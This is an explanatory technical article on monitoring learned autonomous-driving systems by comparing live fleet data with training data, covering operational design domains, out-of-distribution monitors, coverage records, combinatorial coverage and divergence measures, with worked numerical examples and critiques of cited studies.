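# Comparing training data with live driving data in order to monitor learned driving systems

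## What is being compared, and why a monitor needs the comparison

In a learned driving system, engineers train all or much of the driving software on recorded driving. The recordings pair sensor data with what a competent driver did at each moment. Engineers adjust the settings of a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of them, until its output is close to what the driver did. Some developers add simulated driving, where the system also learns by trial and error. The car learns how much room to leave a cyclist from the training data rather than from a rule someone wrote, so anyone who wants to know what the car can handle needs to know what those data contained.

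Engineers traditionally split the driving task into modules. Perception finds lane markings and other road users, prediction estimates where those users will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that this split makes failures easier to locate. But they call the connections between modules brittle, because a perception module can score well on object detection while barely helping the planner. An end-to-end system takes in sensor data and outputs either a planned path or steering and throttle commands, and its developers train the whole system for that final output. The term has broadened over the years, and Guan and colleagues apply it even to systems that build intermediate outputs, such as lists of objects or maps of occupied space,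 provided that training ties these to the final driving behaviour.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end systems, which are networks that run from raw sensor data to steering commands. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has moved from many small models to a few large ones but does not use a single network. A Waymo vice president told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar. He gave no test figures, and Axios points out that the standards he favours suit a company with Waymo's head start. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, whose parts pass each other embeddings and also produce explicit objects and road elements that other software can check. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to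 represent a scene. Scenes that the network treats alike get similar lists, so engineers can compare two scenes by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

A runtime monitor is a component that checks the system while it drives and can raise an alarm or trigger a fallback. Early warning matters because, as Guan and colleagues explain, a learned driver that strays from what the human would have done can enter situations that are rare in its training data, where it makes further errors and strays more. The fallback might be a human at the wheel or a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to bring the vehicle to a stable stop. Stopping can itself be dangerous, so a false alarm can create a hazard as well as annoy the passengers. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, recall simulations in which a remotely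 driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it, a response they judged unsafe.

### Four sets of conditions

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, traffic) that the maker says it designed the system for. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives a toy example with three clauses: motorways only, no pedestrians, and speeds up to 60 km/h. Each clause constrains one attribute and is true or false at a given place and time. The car is inside its ODD while all three are true.

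The target operating domain (TOD), which the standards call the "target operational domain", consists of the real-world conditions a system may experience during its deployment, as defined by the British standards body BSI (2023). It can be wider than the ODD, as FAME's *Target operational domain (TOD)* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded vocabulary, notes. This can easily happen with Shakeri's motorway car. If a driver whose engine has failed gets out and walks along the hard shoulder, the motorway now contains a pedestrian, even if the ODD excludes pedestrians.

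The in-distribution domain is the set of inputs that resemble the training data, by some stated measure and threshold. Inputs outside it are out-of-distribution (OOD). The model scope is the set of inputs on which the trained system gives an acceptable output, whether or not they resemble the training data. A manufacturer can write down an ODD, and a fleet can sample a TOD, but nobody can list a model scope, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. The scope may also change each time engineers retrain the network, even though the ODD document stays the same.

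Suppose a robotaxi's ODD covers every public street in one district, including one with a level crossing that no recording vehicle happened to reach with the barriers down. The closed crossing is a coverage gap because it is inside the ODD but absent from the training data. The car also misjudges the gap in front of an approaching motorcycle when turning left, even though thousands of the recordings contain left turns across oncoming traffic. A delivery van wrapped in bright pink advertising looks like nothing in the recordings, but the car gives it as much room as any other van.

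Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw the operational design domain (ODD), the in-distribution domain and the model scope as overlapping regions and assign a type of monitor to each. ODD monitors check operating conditions against written rules. Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors check whether the input resembles the training data. Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs of failure in the network's internal signals or its output. They place the in-distribution domain wholly inside the ODD, reasoning that developers collect training data to represent an ODD they have already specified. They acknowledge that this placement is a choice and that the two regions do not have to align this way.

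The paper's own test case is a small network that finds the runway in a camera image while an aircraft is landing. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset it used, about 64%, fell within the range of positions and angles that its operational design domain (ODD) allows.

### Why coverage comes first

An OOD alarm means only that the present input resembles the reference set less than the threshold allows. The cause could be a real gap in the recordings or a camera with a changed exposure setting. The absence of an alarm is just as ambiguous. If the monitor raises no alarm on a snowy street, the training data may contain thousands of snowy streets, or they may contain a few dozen overexposed frames that happen to lie close to snow by the chosen measure. Investigating which explanation is right requires a good record of the training data.

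The runway images show that this worry applies in practice. Dario and colleagues discarded the images outside the ODD before training. Otherwise, over a third of the reference set would have come from approaches that the aircraft should never fly, and a monitor fitted to it would have tended to treat those approaches as familiar. The image count was also misleading, because the 6,410 images left for training after some were set aside for validation showed only 22 runways. Images of the same runway are so alike that the team had to split the data by runway to keep near-copies out of the validation set.

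The reference set is hard to define for some current systems. Waymo trains one component of its driving model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and fine-tunes it on driving data so that it can draw on knowledge from outside driving. Comparing live data with the driving data alone would leave out much of what that component learned from.

All this applies only to monitors that compare the scene with training data. A monitor doesn't need that data to reject a path that requires harder braking than the tyres can deliver. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law. Consistency checks don't need training data either. If an object keeps appearing and disappearing between camera frames, something has gone wrong in perception.

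These monitors also have limits. Waymo describes its validation layer as AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), so at least part of the checker presumably has training data too, and live driving may differ from it. A distance check works only for detected objects, so if perception misses a pedestrian and the checker relies on the same perception, the planned path will pass. A trajectory check can flag a problem only once there is a bad trajectory, whereas a reliable alarm for unfamiliar scenes could come earlier. That is the reason to compare live data with training data, but it holds only if unfamiliar scenes tend to precede bad driving.

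### What "out-of-distribution" leaves open

*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) begins by noting that roboticists have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. It is a position paper without experiments, but it distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse.

One comparison is between the distributions that training and deployment data come from. A distributional shift occurs when the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) differs between the two, where *x* is an input such as a camera image and *y* is the correct output. Under covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) does not, as when engineers train a vision model on daytime images and deploy it at night. Under label shift, *p*(*y*) changes but *p*(*x* | *y*) does not. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector moved to a country with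 more pedestrians. The relation between input and output can also change, as when a drone's actuators wear out and the same command no longer produces the same motion.

The other idea is whether a particular model can be trusted on a particular input. A model can fail even when there is no shift between training and deployment, because training data are a finite sample and some inputs will be too rare for the model to have learned them properly. The statement "the data are OOD" could mean either idea, and it remains vague until someone specifies at least the measure, the time scale and the task.

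The differences a monitor can detect depend on what it measures. A horse standing in the road at noon may barely alter an image's brightness or colour saturation, so a monitor built on those statistics will probably miss it. A monitor that measures distance between embeddings might flag the horse, but might not if the network represents it much like a cow or a cyclist. Dario and colleagues point out another problem with using embeddings from the driving network itself. An unusual embedding can result from an unusual scene or from an ordinary scene that the network has processed incorrectly, and the distance alone doesn't show which. They would classify such methods as out-of-model-scope monitoring, though most of the literature calls them OOD detectors.

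The time scale of the comparison matters because driving data arrive in order. Developers typically shuffle frames from many trips and many kinds of weather before training, but a single trip, as Sinha and colleagues observe, usually has one kind of weather. Each frame from a rainy hour may therefore be ordinary, even though the hour as a whole looks nothing like the training mix. A monitor that scores single frames would raise no alarm, while one that compares the whole hour with the training data would, and both would be working correctly. Sinha and colleagues distinguish split-second decisions, whole trips, and the months-long cycle in which a fleet collects data and engineers retrain the model. What counts as a relevant departure from training differs among these time scales.

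How much a missed detection matters depends on the task. Their delivery drone can miss a distant bird of an unfamiliar species without consequence, but it crashes if it misses a nearby tree. They conclude that engineers should judge novelty by its effect on the whole system, including the planner and the fallback. That is surely the right aim, but it makes monitoring harder, because the same unfamiliar object can be harmless at one moment and dangerous at the next.

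### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors give each input a score that rises as the input looks less like the training data, then flag inputs that score above a chosen threshold. Suppose twenty familiar scenes score 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five novel scenes score 12.5, 18.5, 25, 30 and 40.

An engineer who wants to accept 95% of the familiar scenes sets the threshold at 19. One familiar scene in twenty then triggers an alarm, a false alarm rate of 5%. Two of the five novel scenes, those at 12.5 and 18.5, are also accepted. That share, 40%, is the FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95%". Because the familiar scenes are the "positives" here, FPR95 measures the share of novel scenes that the monitor misses, which newcomers often confuse with the false alarm rate.

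AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one novel and one familiar scene in which the novel scene scores higher. In this example that happens in 90 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 90%, where guessing would give 50%. Even with that AUROC, the monitor misses two of the five novel scenes at the chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold to 18 catches one of them but doubles the false alarm rate to 10%. Even 5% is high for driving, because at ten frames a second it averages one false alarm every two seconds, unless the monitor pools its evidence over time.

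All of these numbers measure how well a monitor recognises novel inputs, which is different from recognising inputs that the network gets wrong. Dario and colleagues tested their runway monitors against the network's actual errors. Their OOD monitor computes each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any value is at the extremes of what occurred in training. The ODD monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles are within the permitted ranges. The out-of-model-scope monitor checks whether the network's internal values are within the ranges they took during correct detections. The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images, which showed 79 new runways.

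| Monitor | Errors caught (% of all images) | Correct results rejected (% of all images) | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 6.6 | 38% |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 | 24% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures. Rejecting images at random would give about 20% errors among the rejects, and the OOD monitor did little better, at 21%. With all three monitors running, the system caught about half the errors but needlessly rejected nearly a third of all images. Dario and colleagues consider that loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

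The OOD monitor rejected far more images when they were deliberately degraded. Under medium blur it rejected every image, which caught all the network's errors but also discarded the 58% of images that the network still handled correctly. The monitor detected the blur but could not separate the images the network would get wrong from the rest. It used only four crude image statistics, which Dario and colleagues chose for illustration, so better measures may well do better. Runway detection in single images is also a much narrower task than driving. Still, the result fits earlier work they cite, in which OOD detection was at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

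### What practitioners find hard to specify

In *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) asked people who build safety-critical machine learning why they struggle to write requirements for training data and runtime monitors. They interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. The five participating companies included a carmaker and a developer of automated driving, but also a telecommunications firm and a maker of industrial cameras. Among the interviewees were function developers, a requirements engineer, a functional safety manager and two academics with industry experience. The researchers identified 17 challenges from the interviews and sorted them into six groups.

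Interviews with ten people can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. The company contacts also chose whom to put forward, and a large share of the published quotations came from one developer and test engineer with 25 years in automated driving. The interviews predate the current large driving models, though there is no obvious reason why bigger networks with more training data would have made the problems easier.

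Five interviewees said they had trouble defining what a monitor should measure. A network may report a confidence score, but they could not say which score, at what level, would show that it had classified something correctly. Four described the model as a black box, sometimes for commercial reasons. As the veteran developer explained, "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". This is a serious obstacle to comparing live data with training data, since a carmaker that can't see inside a bought-in model may well lack a full record of its training data too. The veteran developer also said that monitors have to be light because a car has limited computing power, and that correct detections drop when each one has to pass a second check. Another developer objected to relying on the monitor alone for safety, which he thought should come from the monitor and the model together.

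Interviewees found little guidance on training data in the safety standards they worked with, and four said their companies had no clear process for selecting data. Heyn and colleagues trace this partly to "grown habits" that nobody had documented. A requirement might state that images shall contain a road without specifying what kind. Six interviewees said they lacked any criterion for how varied or complete a dataset should be. One recalled being told to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant in practice. The veteran developer wanted proportions: "How much in rainy conditions, and how much should be in snowy situations?" The lack of a criterion also affects monitoring, because companies also use monitors to pick out driving data worth adding to the training set, and without a measure of variety they can't tell which scenes to add.

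## Recording what the training data covers

A coverage record lists the conditions that a training set contains and how much of each there is. Engineers can build one in two forms. They can describe every scene with named attributes, such as road type, weather, light, road users and manoeuvre, and count how often each value occurs. Or they can pass every scene through a neural network, keep the embeddings, and describe where these lie close together and where they thin out. An inspector can read a table of attributes, whereas embeddings can pick up differences that nobody thought to name. Most of the procedure is the same for both:

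1. Freeze a version of the training set and list all its parts, including simulated driving and any data used for pretraining.
2. Cut the recordings into clips of a few seconds and note which trip each clip came from, since neighbouring clips are often near-copies.
3. Give each clip its attribute values, its embedding, or both.
4. Check a sample of the results by hand.
5. Count the clips and the separate trips for each value, combination or cluster, and compare the counts with the ODD.

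Recording coverage does not establish whether the training data contain enough of each condition. The veteran developer whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed, for example, would learn how much snow the data contain but would still not know how much is needed.

### A shared list of attributes

The usual starting point is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), which sorts operating conditions into three classes. Scenery elements are things with a fixed location, such as junctions, road surfaces and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, illumination and data connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle itself. Each class has further subdivisions. For example, "drivable area" divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface, and the types range from motorways to parking spaces. Developers may add their own attributes, provided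 they say how to measure them.

When a developer names a broad attribute in an ODD, ISO requires the ODD to include everything that falls under it. An ODD that includes rain therefore includes all rain, unless the developer states a limit, such as 2.5 mm per hour for a system built only for light rain. The same rule can't apply to training data, because a thousand clips labelled "rain" may all show drizzle. Engineers therefore need labels that make at least the same distinctions as the ODD.

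Shakeri argues that ISO misnamed its list because the attributes describe the world in which any vehicle might drive, while an ODD belongs to one particular system and changes with its sensors. This makes the attributes useful for a coverage record, since engineers can describe the training data, the ODD and the target operating domain in the same terms and look for what one has and another lacks.

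The ISO list leaves out manoeuvres, so developers need a second list to record them. ISO treats behaviour as part of a test scenario, which adds events and actions to the operating conditions. A record built from the ISO attributes alone would show that the data contain junctions, but not whether they contain left turns in front of an approaching motorcycle.

They also need the first list in a form that software can check. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned the ISO taxonomy into a template in Pkl, Apple's configuration language. The template accepts lane widths between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and fills in 2.7 if the engineer enters nothing. It has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so the engineer must choose. Keeping the template under version control shows who changed a definition and why. Defaults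 save effort in an ODD, but a coverage record should explicitly mark missing values as "unknown", because a default would make an unlabelled clip look like one with a 2.7-metre lane.

### Labelling the scenes

Some labels, such as time of day and road type, take almost no work because they come from a clock or a map. Interactions between road users are harder to label because a person or software has to review the clip. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual compromise, in which people label the most important scenes and software labels the rest less accurately.

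In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the resources needed for the second part. The team, from Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, used a list of 68 types of conflict, such as one vehicle turning across another's path. The list came from SHRP2, a US study that classified the conflicts ordinary drivers got into.

The data were 90,000 scenes, each 5 to 15 seconds long, from a fleet with safety drivers. The team labelled 10,000 of them with a mostly automatic tool designed by experts, then used 8,000 of these to fine-tune a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. The model looked at five to eight still frames per scene and answered yes or no for each conflict type. After fine-tuning, it labelled the other 80,000 scenes. SCOUT is a much smaller network, which the team trained to reproduce the model's answers from embeddings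 that the car's perception system had already computed.

On the remaining 2,000 scenes, the vision-language model reached an F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT reached 0.80. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged conflicts that are real, with recall, the share of real conflicts that are flagged, and has a maximum of 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger vision-language model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Labelling all 90,000 scenes would therefore take SCOUT about eight days on one graphics processor, the larger model about ten weeks, and people at least 15,000 hours.

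These savings are impressive, but the scores have limitations. Yildiz and colleagues treat the first 10,000 labels as human ground truth, although a mostly automated tool produced them. If the tool systematically mislabels some kind of conflict, both models will have learned the mistake, and the test will count it as correct. The pipeline also preselects scenes, cutting a clip only where onboard data such as deceleration suggest an interesting event. SCOUT's recall was lowest, at 0.72, for conflicts in which a vehicle turned across or into another's path, such as the one with the motorcycle at the left turn.

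The vision-language model matched the reference on every conflict type in 76.2% of scenes, yet only 84.5% of individual labels agreed. Taken literally, these figures mean that in scenes where the model made any mistake, it got about two-thirds of the labels wrong on average. That seems unlikely, so the agreement rate probably counts something narrower than all 68 answers.

Labelling errors bias a coverage record by understating common conditions and overstating rare or missing ones. Suppose a training set has 100,000 clips, and a labeller finds 80% of the true cases of any condition but wrongly flags 0.5% of the other clips. If 30,000 clips show rain, the labeller will count 24,350, about a fifth too few. If no clip shows a level crossing with its barriers down, the labeller will still count 500, which hides the gap in the data.

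Engineers can correct for this if they know the labeller's error rates. With *N* clips, recall *r* and a false-flag rate *f*, the estimated true count is

(reported count − *f* × *N*) / (*r* − *f*).

This gives zero for the level crossing, which is correct. But if the engineers had measured *f* as 0.4% instead of 0.5%, they would get an estimate of 126 closed crossings when there are none. For rare conditions, having people watch every flagged clip is safer. At 10 to 15 minutes each, 500 clips would take roughly 80 to 125 hours, which is feasible for a car developer. This won't recover the cases that the labeller missed, but it keeps the engineers from mistaking a gap in the training data for coverage.

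### Counting combinations

A training set can contain plenty of rain and plenty of night driving but no rainy nights. Counting one attribute at a time won't reveal this gap, and counting every full combination soon becomes impractical as attributes are added. Six attributes with four values each give 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations.

Combinatorial coverage is a compromise between checking each attribute separately and checking every combination of all the attributes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the share of valid *t*-way value combinations that appear in a dataset, where *t* is the number of attributes considered together. With six attributes that each have four values, there are 15 pairs of attributes with 16 value combinations each, for a total of 240. There are 20 triples of attributes with 64 value combinations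 each, for a total of 1,280.

Each scene contains 15 value pairs, so a small number of scenes can cover many pairs. Dividing the total number of pairs by 15 shows that at least 16 scenes are needed to cover them all. The true minimum is 19, which *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists among the known optimal sizes for covering arrays. A covering array is a list of cases that contains every combination of values of a chosen size, in this case pairs.

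| Combination | Number that exist | In one scene | Most that 19 scenes can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 240 | 15 | 240 (100%) |
| Three attributes | 1,280 | 20 | 380 (30%) |
| All six attributes | 4,096 | 1 | 19 (0.5%) |

Even a set of 40 scenes, which is more than necessary to cover every pair, could include only 1% of the full combinations. A developer who reports "100% pairwise coverage" may therefore have very little data.

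The measure is practical because the number of pairs stays manageable. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), which proposed the measure for driving data, points out that *n* attributes with at most *α* values each have at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 × *α*² pairs. Ten attributes with four values each give 720 pairs, compared with more than a million full combinations. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) also cites a finding from software testing that tests of two-way to four-way combinations can find over 90% of failures.

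I don't think that finding transfers to training data, though.

A network may need many examples of a condition before it learns to handle it, whereas a single software test can expose a fault in the branch it runs. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often combinations occur, as well as whether they occur, in *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*. In their pilot, which used classical algorithms on one public dataset, uneven coverage sometimes hurt performance and sometimes helped, and adding data did not reliably remove its effects. Engineers should store the counts, because no single percentage contains the same information.

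The percentage also depends on choices engineers make before counting. They must divide continuous attributes such as speed into bands, and wider bands make coverage look better. They must also exclude impossible combinations. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool that generates test scenarios, gives the example of a left turn on a straight road. But engineers can easily exclude combinations that are prohibited rather than impossible. Excluding pedestrians on motorways, for example, raises coverage but removes a driver walking along the hard shoulder from the record. Labelling errors also multiply, since one wrong attribute in a clip can create five false pairs and ten false triples.

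### Clusters and density

With embeddings, an engineer doesn't have to choose attributes in advance. To measure density, the engineer can find the distance from each clip to, say, its tenth-nearest neighbour from a different trip. A short distance means that the training set contains many similar scenes. A clustering algorithm can then group nearby embeddings, and a person can watch a few clips from each group and name it, for example "queue at a toll booth".

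Cluster sizes also give a rough idea of what is missing from the training data. *UCS* (2026), a method for choosing examples to show a language model, estimates the number of unseen clusters from how many clusters occur once, twice and so on. It uses a variant of the Good–Turing estimator. The simplest form of that estimator predicts the share of further scenes that will fall into new clusters by dividing the number of clusters seen once by the total number of scenes. If 300 clusters in a set of 10,000 scenes contain a single scene each, about 3% of further scenes should fall into new clusters.

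For driving, that estimate holds only if further scenes come from the same roads and seasons as the recorded ones. Near-identical frames also make it inaccurate. If each frame is counted separately, a rare event that lasts 20 frames is counted 20 times instead of once, so engineers should count events or trips. *UCS* leaves out points that the clustering algorithm cannot place in any group. In driving data, those points may be the rarest scenes, so a coverage record should keep them.

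The result depends heavily on which network computes the embeddings. A network trained to steer may give the van in bright pink advertising almost the same embedding as a white van, because the car should treat both vans alike. A network trained to match pictures with captions may put them far apart. The van can therefore sit in a dense region of one record and a sparse region of the other. Plain distances may also miss information that the embeddings contain. SCOUT reached an F1 of 0.80, while a simple linear classifier on the same embeddings reached only 0.58, which suggests that the embeddings held information about conflicts in a form that a simple rule could not use. Retraining the network also changes the embeddings, so engineers must note which version they used and recompute the whole record after a change.

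### The case against a human description

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, argue that attribute lists are the wrong starting point. People describe a road by its layout, weather and users, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the conditions it handles badly need not have names. Fog may be a bigger problem for a human driver than for the network. They give the example of a piece of street art that an object detector identified as a bus. They worry that developers who cover every category in a human taxonomy will gain false confidence, and would rather probe the network to find its actual operating domain.

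The runway experiment by Dario and colleagues gives Ryan and McDermid some support, since the human-defined ODD was a poor guide to the network's errors. Another of their examples, the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, is weaker. An automated test car failed to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, but a person can name that condition, so the case also supports using a longer list.

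They acknowledge that they are unsure how feasible their alternative is. In practice, someone still has to translate the network's internal regions into terms that a safety engineer can use. An auditor can check the claim "40 clips of closed level crossings" by watching the clips, but can't interpret "adequate density in region 212" until someone describes that region. The region may also move when the network is next retrained. A record that outsiders can audit therefore has to start with named attributes. Embeddings are more useful for finding scenes that the names fail to separate, so that engineers can add names for them to the list.

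### Deriving conditions from data and tracing them back

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order and derive the operating domain from recordings. Each recorded state, described by numbers such as speed and altitude, becomes an anchor point. Around it they place a bell-shaped function *α*ᵢ that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine the functions as

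*α*(*x*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *α*ᵢ(*x*)).

If two anchors give a new state the values 0.6 and 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The state counts as inside the domain if this value reaches a threshold. The team sets the threshold on held-out data so that only a chosen share of genuine states falls outside. The bells are narrower around isolated anchors. Repeated recordings of the same state do not enlarge the domain, but the method keeps a count of them as evidence of coverage.

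The team tested this on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose proper domains it already knew, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states. More than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the domain. At the calibrated threshold, however, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the points inside the domain, because large parts of the domain were missing from the recordings.

That shortfall is the useful result for a coverage record because it shows how much of the declared domain has no data nearby. It can be measured only against a domain defined independently of the data. If a developer adopts the derived region as the ODD, the training data cover it by construction and the record shows no gaps. Christensen and colleagues also stress that the region shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe, and they intend it to support expert judgement. The method may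 be hard to extend to driving, which involves many more attributes, some of them categories rather than numbers. In a sparse test with only five dimensions, the overlap with the true domain at a fixed threshold ranged from under 3% to 59%, depending on the width of the bells.

Rabe (2026), in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, starts from the ODD and links it to individual recordings. He describes the ODD as a set of scenarios, each of which combines the vehicle's own motion, the possible motions of others and the environment. A "support function" maps every scenario to the clips that show it, so an engineer can find the clips for a scenario or the part of the ODD that a clip covers. Rabe wants to check whether every scenario has at least one clip, whether each has some minimum number of clips, and whether the distribution of clips across scenarios is unbiased.

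This is close to what an auditor would want, but it is still a doctoral research plan. The planned tests on public driving datasets have not been done, so there is no evidence yet that the mapping works at scale. Rabe also proposes removing clips that fall outside the ODD. Engineers who do this should record what they removed, since the car may meet those conditions anyway.

### What to write down

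Developers often leave out basic facts about their data. *CroissantMiner* (2026) looked for 30 items of documentation in 602 papers that introduced machine-learning datasets. Robotics papers included the fewest, 17.7 on average. Across all fields, fewer than a quarter of the papers stated when the data were collected. Carmakers may keep better records internally, but outsiders can't check whether they do.

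An entry for one condition need not be long. This invented example is for snow-covered city streets:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Count | 1,500 real clips from 31 trips; 900 simulated clips |
| Source | Own test fleet in two cities; one simulator, version noted |
| Dates | January to March 2024 |
| Sensors | Second-generation camera; current cars carry the third |
| Labels | Vision-language model, version noted; 200 clips checked by hand, 12 wrong |
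| Pretraining | Image network from a supplier; contents unknown |

All the real clips among the 2,400 come from one winter and from a camera that the current cars no longer carry, so the total can make coverage look better than it is. The synthetic share is 37.5%, which a figure for the whole training set might not show. Counting simulated clips separately matters because developers can use them to fill empty cells. In *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018), adding six generated images to five captured ones was enough to reach full pairwise coverage.

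Each entry should also point to the trained model that used the data. Xu and colleagues recommend version trees, which link subsets of the data to saved versions of the network, so that engineers can trace a change in driving to the clips they added or removed.

Pretraining data are the hardest item to fill in. A developer who builds on a supplier's network, or on a general-purpose model such as the one behind part of Waymo's system, may be unable to inspect the data it was trained on. The accurate entry is then "unknown", with the model's name, version and supplier. Entering zero for snow, for example, would be wrong, because the network may have been trained on many snow scenes before it was trained on the developer's clips.

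## Measuring how well fleet data match the training data

Engineers can use a coverage record to compare a whole collection of fleet data, such as a week of driving or the first month in a new city, with the training set. They need to know whether the training data contain every condition the fleet meets, and whether conditions occur in the same proportions in both sets. People tend to use the word "representative" to cover both questions. It is safer to check for missing conditions first, because the total difference in proportions can be small even when a condition is absent from the training data.

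Both checks need a fair sample of the fleet's driving. If cars upload only clips with hard braking, near misses will look more common than they are, so engineers need some clips chosen at random. They should also run the same labeller on both collections, though its mistakes will still make the two look more alike than they are. With the error rates used earlier for rain and level crossings (80% of true cases found, 0.5% of other clips wrongly flagged), a condition present in 1% of training clips and 5% of fleet clips will be measured at 1.3% and 4.5%. It will then appear about 3.5 times as common in the fleet data, when it is actually five times as common.

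### Is anything missing?

A new city can easily bring conditions that are absent from the training data. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) uses Shifts, a public driving dataset with 388,406 training sequences. The dataset's test set adds rain, sleet and snow, as well as two cities that are not in the training set, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv.

The most common measure of difference reacts violently to such a gap. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of operation that condition *x* makes up, and *Q*(*x*) its share of training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of operation from training is

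*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)).

The divergence is zero when all the shares agree, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. If snow occurs in operation but never in training, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. An infinite value is a clear warning, but it prevents comparison from one week to the next, so engineers usually replace the zero training share with a tiny number.

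This repair can hide the gap. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which covers aircraft rather than cars, uses a floor of one in a million. Suppose closed level crossings make up 0.1% of a fleet's driving and none of its training data. With that floor, the crossings add only 0.001 × ln(1,000), or about 0.007 nats, to the total. The paper's proposed scale rates any total below 0.05 as "excellent".

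They avoid the problem by first checking that every band of a variable contains at least one sample, and only then considering the divergence. This is the right order, but a single clip of a closed crossing would meet the requirement, which they acknowledge is weak.

Their data also show the opposite case, where nearly every value is present, but in the wrong proportions. For the difference in altitude between two aircraft, the samples filled about 90% of the bands, but most lay within 500 feet of zero. The target distribution was spread over 2,800 feet either way, and the divergence of 1.04 nats was graded a "fail". But the target was the engineers' own assumption, and Stefani and colleagues note that real encounters cluster at small altitude differences, so the failing grade may be partly due to a poorly chosen target.

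### The standing-water example

Suppose engineers sort clips into three conditions and get these shares:

| Condition | Training | Operation | Operation ÷ training | Term in the KL sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | −0.173 |
| Rain | 19% | 35% | 1.8 | +0.214 |
| Standing water | 1% | 5% | 5.0 | +0.080 |

The total is about 0.12 nats, which is "good" on the same scale. Yet the cars meet standing water five times as often as it appears in the training data, and tyres are most likely to lose their grip in that condition. The KL sum multiplies each logarithm by how common the condition is, so a rare condition adds little to the total. Reports of the total should therefore include the ratios.

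KL divergence also depends on direction. Swapping training and operation in the formula gives 0.098. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence removes this asymmetry by comparing each distribution with their average, *M*:

½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*).

Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence stays finite when a condition is missing and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) names both divergences as ways to detect drift in operating data. In the example, JS divergence is 0.026, and the missing level crossing would add only about 0.0003, so JS is even less useful for finding rare conditions that are missing.

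Total variation distance is easier to explain. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares. Here it is 0.20, so a fifth of the training clips would have to change category for the two collections to match. Standing water accounts for a tenth of that distance.

The grade also depends on the measure. Stefani and colleagues require a good score on Cramér's V as well, which they compute from the chi-squared statistic. That statistic is the sum of the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. Their printed formula is √(*χ*²/*n*), where *n* is the number of samples, and it gives the example a score of 0.41, a "fail". But they don't seem to have used that formula for their results. They report a V of 0.0013 for a variable that failed the chi-squared test, yet with their 1.97 million rows the formula would put *χ*² at about 3,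 which would pass the test easily. Their discussion also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom, which would give the example 0.29, or "moderate". Under either version, a training set rated "good" on KL divergence would miss their pass mark.

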